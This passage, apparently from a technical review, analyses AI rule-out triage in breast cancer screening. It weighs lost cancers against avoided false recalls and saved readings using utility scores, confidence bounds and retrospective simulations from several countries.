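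Fan and colleagues, of the FDA, start from a problem with every simulation that applies the software to mammograms radiologists have already read. These simulations assume that the radiologists would have made the same decisions on the retained examinations. A woman then counts as recalled only if the software retained her examination and the radiologist had recalled her, so the software can remove recalls but never add one. Removing a recall lowers sensitivity if the woman had cancer and raises specificity if she was healthy. Sensitivity can therefore never rise and specificity can never fall, however good or bad the software is.

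Fan and colleagues use expected utility to decide whether the exchange is worthwhile. This method gives each outcome a value, weights it by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. The values reduce to one number, the relative utility U, which is the benefit of recalling a woman with cancer instead of missing her, divided by the benefit of not recalling a healthy woman instead of recalling her. Detecting one more cancer therefore offsets U additional false recalls.

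Suppose a programme has a cancer detection rate D and a recall rate R. Its false recalls are R − D, so its total value is U × D − (R − D), which equals (1 + U) × D − R. Dividing by 1 + U gives the formula:

score = D − R / (1 + U)

The programme with the higher score does better. Fan and colleagues set U at 162 for the United States, so R is divided by 163.

Their formula gives ordinary reading in the Californian data a score of 57.4 per 10,000 women (62.7 cancers found − 866 recalls/163). Triage with a cut-off of 0.05 and no gain in radiologists' performance would score lower, at 56.1 (60.1 − 649/163). With a cut-off of 0.02, triage would score 57.5 (62.5 − 814/163), slightly higher than ordinary reading.

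A quicker way to get the same answer is to divide the false recalls avoided by the detected cancers lost. Triage is worthwhile if the result is larger than U. At 0.05 the result is 2,444 divided by 30, or about 81, which is half of 162. It is 55 at 0.10 and 41 at 0.20. At 0.02 it is 296, but that figure is based on only two lost cancers. With four, it would have been 148 and triage would have failed the test.

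Fan and colleagues reanalysed two published simulations this way, one by Yala and colleagues in Massachusetts and one from Norway, and found no significant improvement at any cut-off in either. They point out that utility fell only slightly when the software ruled out few examinations, and that the reading saved might make up for that loss.

### What if 162 is wrong?

In *Estimating the Relative Utility of Screening Mammography*, Abbey, Eckstein and Boone (2013) inferred the figure of 162 from how American radiologists behaved in a large trial of digital mammography, rather than by asking women or doctors how much a missed cancer matters. A radiologist who recalls more women finds more cancers, but each additional cancer found brings more false recalls. If radiologists stop at the best possible point, the number of false recalls they accept to find the last cancer shows how much they value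 finding a cancer.

If American radiologists recall too many women, perhaps because they fear being sued over a missed cancer, the figure of 162 is too high. The estimate also ranged from 66 to 227 depending on the statistical model, the rating scale and the length of follow-up. Abbey and colleagues argue for the conditions that give 162, with an uncertainty of 14 per cent.

This range is wide enough to change the conclusion from the Californian data. Triage at a cut-off of 0.05 spares 81 false recalls for each cancer missed, so it is an improvement if U is 66 but makes things worse if U is 100 or more. A cut-off of 0.20 makes things worse even if U is 66. Conclusions about high cut-offs are therefore fairly robust, but those about cutting reading by around a third depend on U, which nobody has measured directly.

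The American value does not suit Europe, where recall rates are lower. Fan and colleagues estimated a European value of 111 from older data on how cancer detection changes with the recall rate, using the slope at a recall rate of 3.2 per cent. The lower value gives each missed cancer less weight, which favours triage. But European programmes also make fewer false recalls, so triage has fewer to remove. Neither value allows for differences between women, and Fan and colleagues note that the right figure is probably higher for women at high risk.

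Bernstein and colleagues object that such values are hard to define and hard to justify, economically or ethically. They have a point, but a programme that picks a cut-off without stating a value still implies one. A programme that chooses 0.05 accepts losing one detected cancer for about 81 false recalls avoided and 1,370 readings saved. They also fault the method for ignoring cancers that radiologists would have missed anyway. This criticism seems mistaken where the detection rate is the measure, because such cancers add nothing to the rate with or without triage. Their criticism that the method leaves out any improvement by radiologists is fair.

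Fan and colleagues partly answer this. They argue that radiologists should become more willing to recall patients when cancer is more common among the retained examinations, and that a sensible adjustment would make the true utility higher than the simulated one. The simulated utility is then a lower bound, provided that radiologists adjust in the right direction and keep reading as carefully as before.

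The score also leaves out radiologists' time. In the Californian data, a cut-off of 0.05 would save 41,127 readings, or about 685 hours at one minute each. It would also avoid 2,444 recalls, which would save about 2,440 hours if each took the hour of radiologist time that the Norwegian study assumed. American assessments may take less time, but in a single-reading clinic with a high recall rate, most of the time saved could well come from avoided recalls.

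### Agreement between software and radiologist

Two products with the same sensitivity and specificity can have quite different effects as rule-out software, depending on whether they make the same mistakes as radiologists. Several of the same FDA scientists worked out the theory in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues, 2026). They varied the correlation between software and radiologist using copulas, functions that join two sets of scores into one joint distribution with a chosen correlation.

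Rule-out triage works better the more the software and the radiologist agree on women with cancer, and the less they agree on women without it. If both give low scores to the same cancers, the cancers the software rules out are mostly ones the radiologist would have missed anyway. If they disagree about healthy women, the software rules out many of those the radiologist would have recalled unnecessarily. Software that recalls women automatically works better with less agreement on women with cancer and more agreement on women without it. In three mammography datasets, the performance that Mastrianni and colleagues projected for radiologists with AI was consistent with this theory.

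Both effects are visible in the Californian figures. Radiologists had found 83 per cent of all the cancers. If their misses had been unrelated to Mirai's, they would have found about 185 of the 223 cancers ruled out at 0.20, but they had found only 141. Because the two tended to miss the same cancers, triage would have lost about 44 fewer detected cancers. Radiologists had also falsely recalled 8.1 per cent of all cancer-free women. If these recalls had been unrelated to Mirai's results, triage would have spared 6,880 women a false recall, but it would actually have spared 5,803.

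The net loss in cancer detections measured at one clinic depends partly on its radiologists. A clinic whose radiologists are better at finding the subtle cancers that the software overlooks would lose more detections by leaving the same mammograms unread.

### How far a sample can prove safety

A programme that finds no cancers among its ruled-out examinations cannot conclude that the cancer rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none in n examinations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the highest rate that keeps this chance at 5 per cent or more, which is about 3/n. After 3,000 ruled-out examinations without a cancer, the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. A bound of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 such examinations.

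All 30,000 examinations must be ones the software ruled out. If it rules out 36 per cent, a programme has to screen about 83,000 women to collect that many, and then follow those women long enough for any cancers to appear. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking of any result of zero how thorough the search was and how long the researchers followed the patients. Both questions matter here because a programme that never checks its unread mammograms will at first find no cancers in them, even if some are present.

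When some cancers do turn up, the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) method extends the same reasoning by finding the highest cancer rate at which a count that low or lower would still occur 5 per cent of the time. With one cancer in n examinations, the 95 per cent upper bound is about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n. At the most cautious cut-off in the Californian table, 0.02, there were three cancers in 11,287 examinations. The observed rate is below 3 in 10,000, but the upper bound is about 7 in 10,000.

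Setting the cut-off also requires enough cancers. When Li and colleagues required their guarantee to hold for patients with the outcome, and not just on average, the software sent nearly everyone back to a doctor because it had too few such patients to learn from. By their formula, guaranteeing that at most 2 per cent of cancers are missed requires at least 49 cancers for calibration, or about 6,400 screening examinations at Californian rates. With fewer cancers, the method has to send everyone to a doctor.

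Shafie and colleagues built the bound into the training of their model, TRUST. Before each pass through the data, the program recalculated a provisional cut-off, the highest at which the 95 per cent upper bound on the cancer rate among ruled-out images was no more than 1 per cent. During the pass, it penalised the model for any cancer image that scored below this cut-off or just above it. This was meant to raise the scores of cancer images well above the cut-off, so that a small error would not leave them unread.

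They then set the final cut-offs using a fifth of the examinations and tested them on the other four-fifths, since a bound calculated on the examinations used to set the cut-off would be too optimistic. They counted each examination once, however many images it had, because images of the same woman are not independent. The test used a stricter upper bound of 99 per cent.

| Training and test data | Sensitivity target | Caseload reduction | 99% upper bound on cancer among ruled-out examinations |
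|---|---|---|---|
| Newfoundland and Labrador | 98% | 19.7% | 0.70% |
| Newfoundland and Labrador | 95% | 21.7% | 0.81% |
| US and Australian | 98% | 14.3% | 1.06% |
| US and Australian | 95% | 19.7% | 1.28% |
| Trained on US and Australian, tested on Newfoundland and Labrador | 98% | 13.0% | 1.06% |
| Trained on US and Australian, tested on Newfoundland and Labrador | 95% | 19.9% | 1.37% |

With ordinary training, the same model ruled out 7 per cent of the American and Australian examinations at the 98 per cent target, and it missed both targets on the Canadian data. Recalculating the cut-off during training also worked better than keeping it fixed. The caseload reductions are still small, at 13 to 22 per cent, probably because the model ranks examinations rather poorly, with an AUC of about 0.72 compared with 0.98 for Google's software in London.

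The test samples contained more cancer than a screening clinic sees, 2.5 per cent of examinations in the Canadian data and 4.1 per cent in the other, so the bounds look weaker than they are beside an average cancer rate of 0.76 per cent. They are wide mostly because the numbers are small. In the first row of the table, the model ruled out about 947 examinations, and a single cancer among them corresponds to a bound of 0.70 per cent. The sample that set the Canadian cut-offs held 30 cancers, so even the 95 per cent target allowed only one below the cut-off.

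Another limit of the certificate is that its bound covers all cancers among the ruled-out examinations, like the gross false omission rate, and does not distinguish those a radiologist would have found. The test scores also came from five models, each trained on a different part of the data, whereas a clinic would install one. Shafie and colleagues warn against treating the bound as a guarantee of future clinical safety.

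A radiologist in Ontario earns about 31 Canadian dollars for interpreting a screening mammogram, so leaving 947 examinations unread saves roughly 29,000 dollars for each cancer left unread. If cancer were as rare as in the Californian data, the saving per unread cancer would be about three times as large. Shafie and colleagues cite a Canadian analysis in which treatment costs about 14,500 dollars for the earliest stage and more than 500,000 for some advanced disease. Treating a single cancer that grew to an advanced stage before diagnosis could therefore cost more than the unread mammograms had saved.

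## Simulations on past double-read mammograms

Bernstein and colleagues got their Californian figures from a simulation that applied triage to mammograms radiologists had already read. Much of the evidence on rule-out triage in double-reading programmes comes from the same method.

### How a simulation works

Researchers run the software on a programme's stored examinations and pick a cut-off score. They count every examination at or below it as normal, whatever the radiologists decided, and keep the radiologists' decisions for the rest. They then recount the recalls and screen-detected cancers and compare them with the original totals.

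Suppose two radiologists recalled a woman in 2014 and she turned out to have cancer. With a cut-off of 7, an AI score of 8 leaves her recall in place, and her cancer counts as found. A score of 6 changes her result to normal, and her cancer counts as missed. If she had been healthy, the score of 6 would have counted as an avoided false recall. Each ruled-out examination also saves two readings, one per radiologist.

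Simulations on past mammograms don't change anyone's care, so researchers can try any number of cut-offs on the same women. A large archive also includes hundreds of cancers, which would take years to collect in a trial.

### The first simulations

*Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, a 2019 feasibility study, pooled nine earlier experiments in which 101 radiologists had rated digital mammograms. The 2,652 examinations came from seven countries, and 653 of them had cancer. The researchers ran Transpara version 1.4 on the examinations and, for those it ruled out, changed every radiologist's rating to the lowest possible level of suspicion. The paper's author affiliations include ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara.

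With a cut-off of 2, radiologists would have read 17 per cent fewer examinations, and 1 per cent of the cancers would have gone unread. With a cut-off of 5, they would have read 47 per cent fewer, and 7 per cent of the cancers would have gone unread. The cut-off of 5 would also have left unread 27 per cent of the examinations with benign lesions, some of which would have led to a false recall if read.

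The team judged these results by the radiologists' average AUC, with a non-inferiority margin of 0.05. Every cut-off except 9 passed. This test is too lenient for rule-out triage. With a cut-off of 9, radiologists would have read only the highest category, which held 72.5 per cent of the cancers, so more than a quarter would have gone unread. The AUC still fell by only 2 per cent, partly because triage also removed benign lesions that radiologists had found suspicious.

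The 7 per cent figure may overstate how many cancers a screening programme would miss. About half of the examinations came from clinical practice, and doctors had found some of the cancers by touch, ultrasound or tomosynthesis. Such cancers can be nearly invisible on a two-dimensional mammogram. The paper shows one such cancer, with a score of 1 or 2, that none of six radiologists had recalled.

In 2020 a team led by Karin Dembrower of the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm applied Lunit's software to the mammograms of 7,364 women, 547 of whom had a cancer diagnosis. Ridley reported in *AI software can cut screening mammography workload* that ruling out the lowest-scoring 60 per cent would have missed no screen-detected cancers. Ruling out 70 per cent would have missed 0.3 per cent of them, and ruling out 80 per cent would have missed 2.6 per cent. These percentages fit a sample of 347 screen-detected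 cancers, with one missed at the 70 per cent threshold and nine at 80 per cent. Missing none of 347 cancers is a good result, but it is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 0.9 per cent.

### Leaving half, 70 or 90 per cent unread in Norway

Both early samples had a far higher proportion of cancers than ordinary screening does. In 2022, Larsen and colleagues instead used a complete series of 122,969 digital examinations from ordinary screening of 47,877 women in central Norway between 2009 and 2018. Radiologists had detected 752 cancers at screening, and another 205 women had interval cancers within two years. The researchers scored every examination with Transpara 1.7 and tested 11 ways of dividing the work between the software and radiologists.

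Three of the 11, numbered 3, 4 and 5 in the paper, are pure rule-out triage, in which two radiologists read every mammogram the software retains. The table uses the nominal shares for Transpara's ten categories.

| Cut-off | Examinations ruled out | Consensus cases | Recalls | Screen-detected cancers | Cancers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (double reading) | 0% | 10,790 | 3,896 | 752 | 0 |
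| 5 | 50% | 7,955 | 3,201 | 735 | 17 |
| 7 | 70% | 5,894 | 2,564 | 719 | 33 |
| 9 | 90% | 2,805 | 1,437 | 653 | 99 |

A cut-off of 5 saves about 123,000 readings and misses 17 cancers, or one for every 7,200 readings saved. Raising the cut-off from 5 to 7 means one more missed cancer for every 3,100 additional readings saved, and raising it from 7 to 9 means one more for every 750. At a minute per reading, that last step saves about 12 hours of a radiologist's time for each additional cancer missed.

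The false recalls avoided do not make up for the lost cancers. At a cut-off of 5, triage would have spared 678 healthy women a recall but lost 17 cancers, or about 40 recalls avoided for each cancer lost. Fan and colleagues estimated that in Europe, detecting one cancer is worth 111 false recalls. Triage would have avoided no more false recalls per lost cancer at a cut-off of 7, and fewer at 9.

The case for triage in Norway therefore rests on radiologists' time. With the time allowances from Hovda and colleagues' study, a cut-off of 5 would save about 2,050 hours of reading and roughly another 1,300 through fewer consensus meetings and recalls, or nearly 200 hours for each cancer missed. Larsen and colleagues did not estimate hours. They expect radiologists to spend longer on high-scoring examinations than on the easy ones that triage removes, so the true saving is probably smaller.

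If one radiologist instead of two had read the examinations above a cut-off of 5, the programme would have lost 101 cancers instead of 17. The additional 84 were in examinations that only the second reader had marked as suspicious. In these data, the second reader of the high-scoring half added about five times as many cancers as both readers of the low-scoring half found together.

Keeping one radiologist on the low-scoring half, and two on the rest, would have reduced the loss from 17 cancers to five. That would take about 61,500 readings to find 12 cancers, or one for every 5,100 readings. A simulation can estimate this yield, but it cannot determine whether this is a good use of a radiologist's time, which is the central question about rule-out triage in a double-reading programme.

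### Tomosynthesis in Norway

Leaving a tomosynthesis examination unread saves more time than leaving a digital mammogram unread, because tomosynthesis takes longer to read. Dahlblom, Dustler and colleagues (2022), in *Breast cancer screening with digital breast tomosynthesis*, tested several uses of AI on 14,772 examinations from a screening trial in which two radiologists had read both the tomosynthesis and the digital images. In a thesis, Dahlblom concludes that leaving the half with the lower AI scores unread would reduce the tomosynthesis reading workload to that of digital mammography. A programme could then switch to tomosynthesis, the better imaging method, without needing more reading time.

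Moshina and colleagues (2026) ran a larger simulation on 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations from the Norwegian programme. In a commentary on the study, Chae reports an AUC of 0.93 for screen-detected and interval cancers together. Letting the software compare each examination with the woman's earlier ones did not change the AUC significantly. Triage could have cut human reading by about 70 per cent while missing 2.7 per cent of the screen-detected cancers. If two radiologists still read the rest, this saving means leaving about 70 per cent of the examinations unread.

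At Norway's usual detection rate of about six per 1,000, a sample this size would include about 190 screen-detected cancers, and 2.7 per cent of those is about five women. Tomosynthesis tends to find more cancers, so the real number may be a little higher, but a few unusual cases could still change the percentage a good deal.

### Second reading in France

Unlike the Norwegian studies, the French study by Tourasse and colleagues (2026) examined how many second readings AI could have made unnecessary. In the French programme, a woman whose first radiologist sees an abnormality goes straight to further tests, and a second radiologist reads only the examinations that the first called normal or benign. According to the trial registry MedPath, the researchers collected such examinations from six radiology centres for the years 2015 to 2019, which left time for two years of follow-up.

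Murphy reports in *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%* that the software rated 76.6 per cent of 55,589 examinations of 42,419 women aged 50 to 74 as low risk. There were 183 additional recalls, and 12 of the recalled women had cancer. Murphy attributes these recalls to the AI, but they almost certainly came from the second radiologists, because one of the 12 cancers was in the low-risk group.

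On that interpretation, second radiologists found one cancer in about 42,600 low-risk examinations and 11 in about 13,000 others, or one in 1,200. Dropping the second reading for the low-risk group looks like a very good trade-off, but the estimate is rough. With only 12 cancers, the true share of second-reader detections that would be lost could be as high as a third.

A radiologist had still read each of those low-risk examinations. The sample did not include cancers that the first radiologists noticed, so the study can't show how many of them the software would have rated as low risk. It supports reducing two readers to one, but provides almost no evidence about leaving examinations unread.

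In France, second reading as a whole found one cancer for about every 4,600 examinations, close to the one per 5,100 found by a single radiologist reading the low-scoring half of the Norwegian examinations. The women and the software differ, but a health service that pays for second reading at the French yield would need a reason to give up first reading with nearly the same yield.

### The results side by side

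The French study used Therapixel's MammoScreen software, according to the vendor RT Medical. A dash in the table marks a missing figure.

| Simulation | Examinations | AI system | Share ruled out | Screen-detected cancers lost | Change in recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries, 2019 | 2,652 | Transpara 1.4 | 17% | 1% (all cancers) | – |
| | | | 47% | 7% (all cancers) | – |
| Sweden, 2020 | 7,364 | Lunit | 60% | 0% | – |
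| | | | 70% | 0.3% | – |
| | | | 80% | 2.6% | – |
| Norway, digital, 2022 | 122,969 | Transpara 1.7 | 50% | 2.3% | 3.2% to 2.6% |
| | | | 70% | 4.4% | 3.2% to 2.1% |
| | | | 90% | 13.2% | 3.2% to 1.2% |
| Norway, tomosynthesis, 2026 | 30,724 | Commercial model | About 70% | 2.7% | – |
| France, 2026 | 55,589 | MammoScreen | 76.6% (second reading only) | 1 of 12 found by the second reader | – |

With about half of the examinations unread, the loss fell from 7 per cent in 2019 to 2.3 per cent in 2022, though part of that fall must come from the different mix of cancers. With 70 per cent unread, the loss shows no steady trend. It was 0.3 per cent in Sweden and 4.4 per cent in Norway two years later. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system* found a loss of 1.8 per cent in its million Norwegian examinations. Differences in product, machine and population seem to matter at least as much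 as the year.

The Norwegian comparison of two Transpara versions on the same women gives better evidence of progress. At a cut-off of 7, the newer version missed about a third as many screen-detected cancers as the older one. The 2022 results in the table come from the older version, so they probably underestimate how well the software now on sale performs.

### Where the method can mislead

Every simulation in the table that leaves mammograms with no reader assumes that radiologists would read the retained ones as they did before. The recorded decisions come from radiologists who saw about six cancers in every 1,000 examinations. In Norway, they would have seen 12 per 1,000 at a cut-off of 5 and 53 per 1,000 at a cut-off of 9. Like Bernstein and colleagues, the 2019 team thought this higher proportion of cancers might help radiologists find more of them. The team also suggested that radiologists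 could deliberately recall more readily among the retained examinations to make up for the cancers lost. Larsen and colleagues add that seeing the software's scores and marks may also change radiologists' decisions.

Keeping the old decisions also means that triage can remove recalls but not add them, as Fan and colleagues pointed out. The falls in recall in the table therefore follow from the method. In a real programme, recall can rise. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a prospective trial in Córdoba, Spain, in which low-scoring examinations went unread and radiologists had AI support for the rest. Both recall and cancer detection rose by about 15 per cent.

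Larsen and colleagues noted that 45 women with interval cancers had AI scores above 5 and had already come up at a consensus meeting. If the meeting had recognised all 45 cancers, detection at that cut-off would have been 6.3 per 1,000 instead of 6.0, and higher than the 6.1 of ordinary double reading. This gain would require the software to mark the right spot and the radiologists to change their minds about a finding they had dismissed. It also isn't a benefit of leaving mammograms unread, because a programme could show the software's marks at consensus and still have two people read every mammogram.

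To find more cancers, Dembrower and her colleagues proposed extra imaging, such as MRI, for women with very high AI scores whom radiologists had passed as normal. The top 5 per cent of scores included 27 per cent of the women who later had an interval cancer and 35 per cent of those whose cancer was found at the next screening. These are upper limits, since MRI would have to find every one of these cancers months or years early to reach these figures. The extra scans would also take up some of the time saved.

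Researchers often choose the cut-off on the same women they use to test it. The Swedish result of 60 per cent unread with no cancer missed was obtained this way. A search for the largest share that misses no cancer will tend to stop just short of the first missed cancer, and another group of women may include a cancer that scores lower. Larsen and colleagues avoided this problem in their triage scenarios by using categories that Transpara's maker had set on other data. The Dutch team that added a measure of uncertainty to its scores avoided it by splitting its archive by woman, so that no woman's mammograms were used both to set the thresholds and to test them, according to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*.

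Exclusions also make the workload savings look larger. Larsen and colleagues started with 132,195 examinations and left out 7 per cent. If a working programme had to send the same share straight to radiologists, a cut-off that rules out half of the remaining examinations would remove 46.5 per cent of the caseload.

Most of these studies mainly report the share of screen-detected cancers that would be lost, which includes only cancers the radiologists found. Cancers that both radiologists missed are left out unless researchers follow the women, as Larsen and colleagues did for two years. In the French study, RT Medical reports 0.47 interval cancers per 1,000 low-risk examinations and 2.16 per 1,000 of the others. Given the size of each group, that is about 20 and 28 cancers, so roughly two-fifths of the interval cancers were in examinations the software had rated as low risk.

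Those 20 women would have had a normal result with or without AI. But the 17 women in Norway would have lost a diagnosis with AI, and the simulation does not show what would have happened to them afterwards. How much a later diagnosis would have harmed them depends on what kind of cancer they had.

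## Which cancers are among the unread mammograms

The cancers in ruled-out examinations fall into three groups, and leaving mammograms unread directly causes the miss in only one of them:

- **Lost cancers** are those for which a radiologist would have recalled the woman. She gets a normal result instead of a diagnosis.
- **Overlooked cancers** left a sign on the mammogram, but radiologists would have passed it as normal anyway.
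- **Invisible cancers** left no sign that radiologists can find, even when they know where the tumour later appeared.

Lost cancers are easy to count in a simulation because they are the screen-detected cancers that score at or below the cut-off. Overlooked and invisible cancers are both found later, mostly as interval cancers, and radiologists have to re-examine the earlier mammogram to tell them apart.

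### A million Norwegian examinations

*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system* tested a commercial product, Vara 2.8, on 1,017,208 examinations from ten Norwegian centres between 2004 and 2021. Double reading had found 5,977 cancers, and 1,812 interval cancers followed within two years. Vara gives each examination two scores, one for picking out normal examinations and one for picking out suspicious ones. The researchers ranked the examinations by the first score and counted the lowest 50, 70, 80 or 90 per cent as ruled out.

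The table's last column applies Bernstein and colleagues' break-even idea to these counts. It gives the share of the interval cancers among the retained examinations that radiologists would have to start finding to make up for the lost cancers.

| Share ruled out | Lost cancers (of 5,977) | Interval cancers ruled out (of 1,812) | Sensitivity | Gain needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 76.7% | – |
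| 50% | 21 (0.4%) | 342 (18.9%) | 76.5% | 1% |
| 70% | 107 (1.8%) | 625 (34.5%) | 75.4% | 9% |
| 80% | 200 (3.3%) | 838 (46.2%) | 74.2% | 21% |
| 90% | 423 (7.1%) | 1,116 (61.6%) | 71.3% | 61% |

Every interval cancer is a miss in the sensitivity figures here. The paper reports a sensitivity of 75.3 per cent for the 70 per cent cut-off, but its own counts give 75.4 per cent.

With 70 per cent of mammograms ruled out, about one woman in 9,500 screened would have a cancer missed that is now detected. Norway screens about 250,000 women a year, so this would be about 26 women a year. The number of cancers missed per reading saved rises steeply as more mammograms are ruled out. Ruling out the lowest-scoring half misses one cancer for every 48,000 readings saved. Going from 50 to 70 per cent misses one for every 4,700 additional readings saved, from 70 to 80 one for every 2,200, and from 80 to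 90 one for every 900.

Radiologists had found 107 (15 per cent) of the 732 cancers in the unread 70 per cent of mammograms, so reading those mammograms would not have caught most of these cancers. In the Californian data, at a similar caseload reduction, radiologists had found 141 (63 per cent) of the 223 cancers ruled out. Part of this gap arises because Bernstein and colleagues followed women for one year instead of two and so recorded fewer interval cancers, but the difference in software explains more of it. Mirai ruled out 20 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had found, compared with 1.8 per cent for Vara.

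Another product, Transpara, gave a result similar to Vara's. Larsen and colleagues compared two versions of it, and the newer one would have missed 1.4 per cent of screen-detected cancers at a similar caseload reduction.

### What the lost cancers looked like

The researchers compared the 107 lost cancers with the screen-detected cancers that Vara had rated most suspicious (the top 3 per cent of scores). The table also shows the interval cancers from the unread 70 per cent, which doctors measured and described at diagnosis, up to two years after the screening examination. All rows after the first cover only invasive cancers with the relevant data.

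| | Lost cancers (107) | Screen-detected cancers in the top 3% of scores (4,871) | Interval cancers in the unread 70% (625) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive | 85.1% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| Median diameter | 10 mm | 13 mm | 16 mm |
| Grade 3 (the most abnormal cells) | 16.9% | 20.4% | 38.9% |
| Spread to lymph nodes | 18.4% | 21.4% | 30.9% |
| Triple-negative (lacking three common drug targets) | 9.2% | 5.1% | 18.8% |
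| Asymmetry | 34.9% | 13.5% | 24.2% |
| Mass without spikes or calcifications | 31.3% | 15.3% | 14.5% |
| Spiculated (spiky) mass | 21.7% | 46.8% | 47.6% |
| Calcifications alone | 1.2% | 11.9% | 1.3% |

The lost cancers were smaller than those Vara rated highly and slightly less often grade 3. Some may never have caused symptoms in the woman's lifetime, as is true of some cancers found by screening. But 15 of the lost cancers were grade 3, 16 had spread to lymph nodes and seven were triple-negative, with some overlap likely. Screening is also meant to find invasive tumours while they are small, such as those measuring 10 millimetres.

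The lost cancers more often looked benign. Masses and asymmetries usually are benign, and the researchers note that radiologists rely on a woman's earlier mammograms to judge them. Other software also seems to give higher scores to cancers with obvious shapes. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, reviewed 120 screen-detected cancers that two other AI models had both placed in their top 5 per cent. Of these, 35 were spiculated masses and only two were asymmetries.

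Radiologists had suspected some of the lost cancers more strongly than others. In 12 of the 107, both had independently given a score of 3 or more out of 5, and the researchers concede that the software should most likely have scored these higher. In another 40, one radiologist had scored the breast as normal and the other as probably benign, so the diagnosis depended on one cautious reader and a consensus meeting. With only one of the two radiologists reading, about half of those 40 would have been overlooked instead, so whether a cancer counts as lost or overlooked depends partly on who read the mammogram.

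### Cancers that radiologists also missed

*Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, a 2021 study from southern Sweden, tested whether software could have caught the cancers of 429 women who developed interval cancers between 2013 and 2017. Two radiologists looked again at each woman's screening mammogram, then at the one from the time of diagnosis. They judged that 56 cancers (13 per cent) had been missed or misread at screening, 113 (26 per cent) had shown minimal signs that did not clearly justify a recall, and 260 (61 per cent) had not been visible.

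Transpara 1.5 gave 143 of the 429 examinations its top score of 10. In 83 of these, the cancer was visible in hindsight and the software marked the right spot, so it could have prevented at most 19 per cent of the interval cancers. Thirty-five women died or had cancer that spread to distant organs. The software gave eight of their examinations a top score and marked the right spot, and 20 of the 35 cancers were not visible on the mammograms.

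The same scores had a median of 9.7 for the missed or misread interval cancers, 9.0 for those with minimal signs and 6.7 for the invisible ones. Rule-out triage with a cut-off of 7 would have left unread the mammograms for at least 130 of the 260 invisible cancers, but for at most about 40 of the 169 with some visible sign. One 56-year-old woman whose mammogram showed nothing even in hindsight had a 27-millimetre triple-negative tumour sixteen months later.

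The Swedish reviewers knew that every woman had gone on to have cancer, which tends to make radiologists quicker to see signs of it. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, reduced this bias by mixing the mammograms with 90 normal ones and not telling the radiologists where the tumours were. The three radiologists would have sent 37 of 119 Swiss interval cancers (31 per cent) for further tests. The software, ProFound AI, scored only two of these cancers below 10 out of 100, but 37 of the other 82.

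Results for tomosynthesis are similar, though the numbers are small. Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 interval cancers from Bergen in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, and 19 had a Transpara score of 7 or lower. Twelve of the 19 were invisible, six had subtle signs and one was an obvious miss. *Mammographic classification of interval breast cancers and artificial intelligence performance* (2025), which followed American women for a year, reports that the AI gave a score of 8 or more to 90 per cent of the cancers missed through a reading error.

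Most of the 625 interval cancers in the unread Norwegian examinations were probably invisible on the mammogram. If the Bergen proportions held, about 30 would have been obvious misses, but one case in 19 is a weak basis for that estimate. Better software should barely change the number of invisible cancers. This may be why the Transpara update cut the number of lost cancers by two-thirds while the number of interval cancers below the cut-off rose slightly.

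### Software and radiologists miss different cancers

Radiologists and software miss some of the same cancers but not all of them, so a human reading may still add something to a low score. Among the interval cancers in the Norwegian data, 344 were in the top 3 per cent of Vara's scores, and both radiologists had scored 226 of those examinations as normal.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* gives the clearest comparison of the cancers the software finds and those it misses. It lists ten cancers that only the software found. Six were wholly or partly lobular, a type that tends to grow in thin lines of cells and is hard to see. All ten were sensitive to oestrogen, which usually means a better outlook. Of the cancers the software missed, four scored 7 or lower out of 10. Three of those four lacked both the oestrogen receptor and HER2, two of the main drug targets, and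 25 to 40 per cent of their cells were dividing, a sign of fast growth. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a cancer with a low score isn't necessarily mild.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* also found differences between the cancers missed by the software and those missed by radiologists. Of 95 cancers, the software missed eight, which averaged 10 millimetres and included seven masses. Fifteen were each missed by at least one first reader, and these averaged 16 millimetres and included six lobular cancers. The two totals can't be compared directly, because several radiologists read each case and a miss by any of them counted.

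In a larger Korean study of 1,097 cancers, Lunit's software missed 17.2 per cent of luminal cancers (the common, hormone-sensitive type) and 14.5 per cent of triple-negative ones, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Reliability of mammography analysis*. Radiologists judged 61.7 per cent of the missed invasive cancers to be detectable, according to ecancer's *AI effective at detecting advanced breast cancer but misses some cases*. Dense tissue, distorted breast structure and tumours outside the glandular tissue contributed to the misses. A rule-out cut-off would be lower, so fewer such cancers would go unread.

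Researchers sometimes also credit software with detecting invisible cancers. In *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, 120 Norwegian interval cancers had a Transpara score of 10. The software had marked the right place in 93 of them, including 37 where radiologists saw nothing in hindsight. Some of these correct marks may be due to chance, because the software marked the cancer in both views of the breast less often when it was fainter or invisible (14 of 68 cases) than when it was clearly visible or showed significant minimal signs (12 of 25).

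In rule-out triage, these differences help only on the examinations that radiologists still read, where a mark from the software may draw attention to a cancer that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. On a ruled-out examination, no radiologist can catch what the software missed. The number of cancers missed this way can be small if the cut-off is cautious. *Diagnostic capabilities of artificial intelligence as an additional reader* (Seker, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in a Turkish programme, Lunit's software gave its lowest scores to 39 per cent of cancer-free mammograms and five of 105 cancers. Radiologists had found only one of those five. The researchers could retrieve only 5,271 of the programme's 22,621 mammograms and excluded 135 of those, so the sample may not be representative.

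### Why interval cancers take years to count

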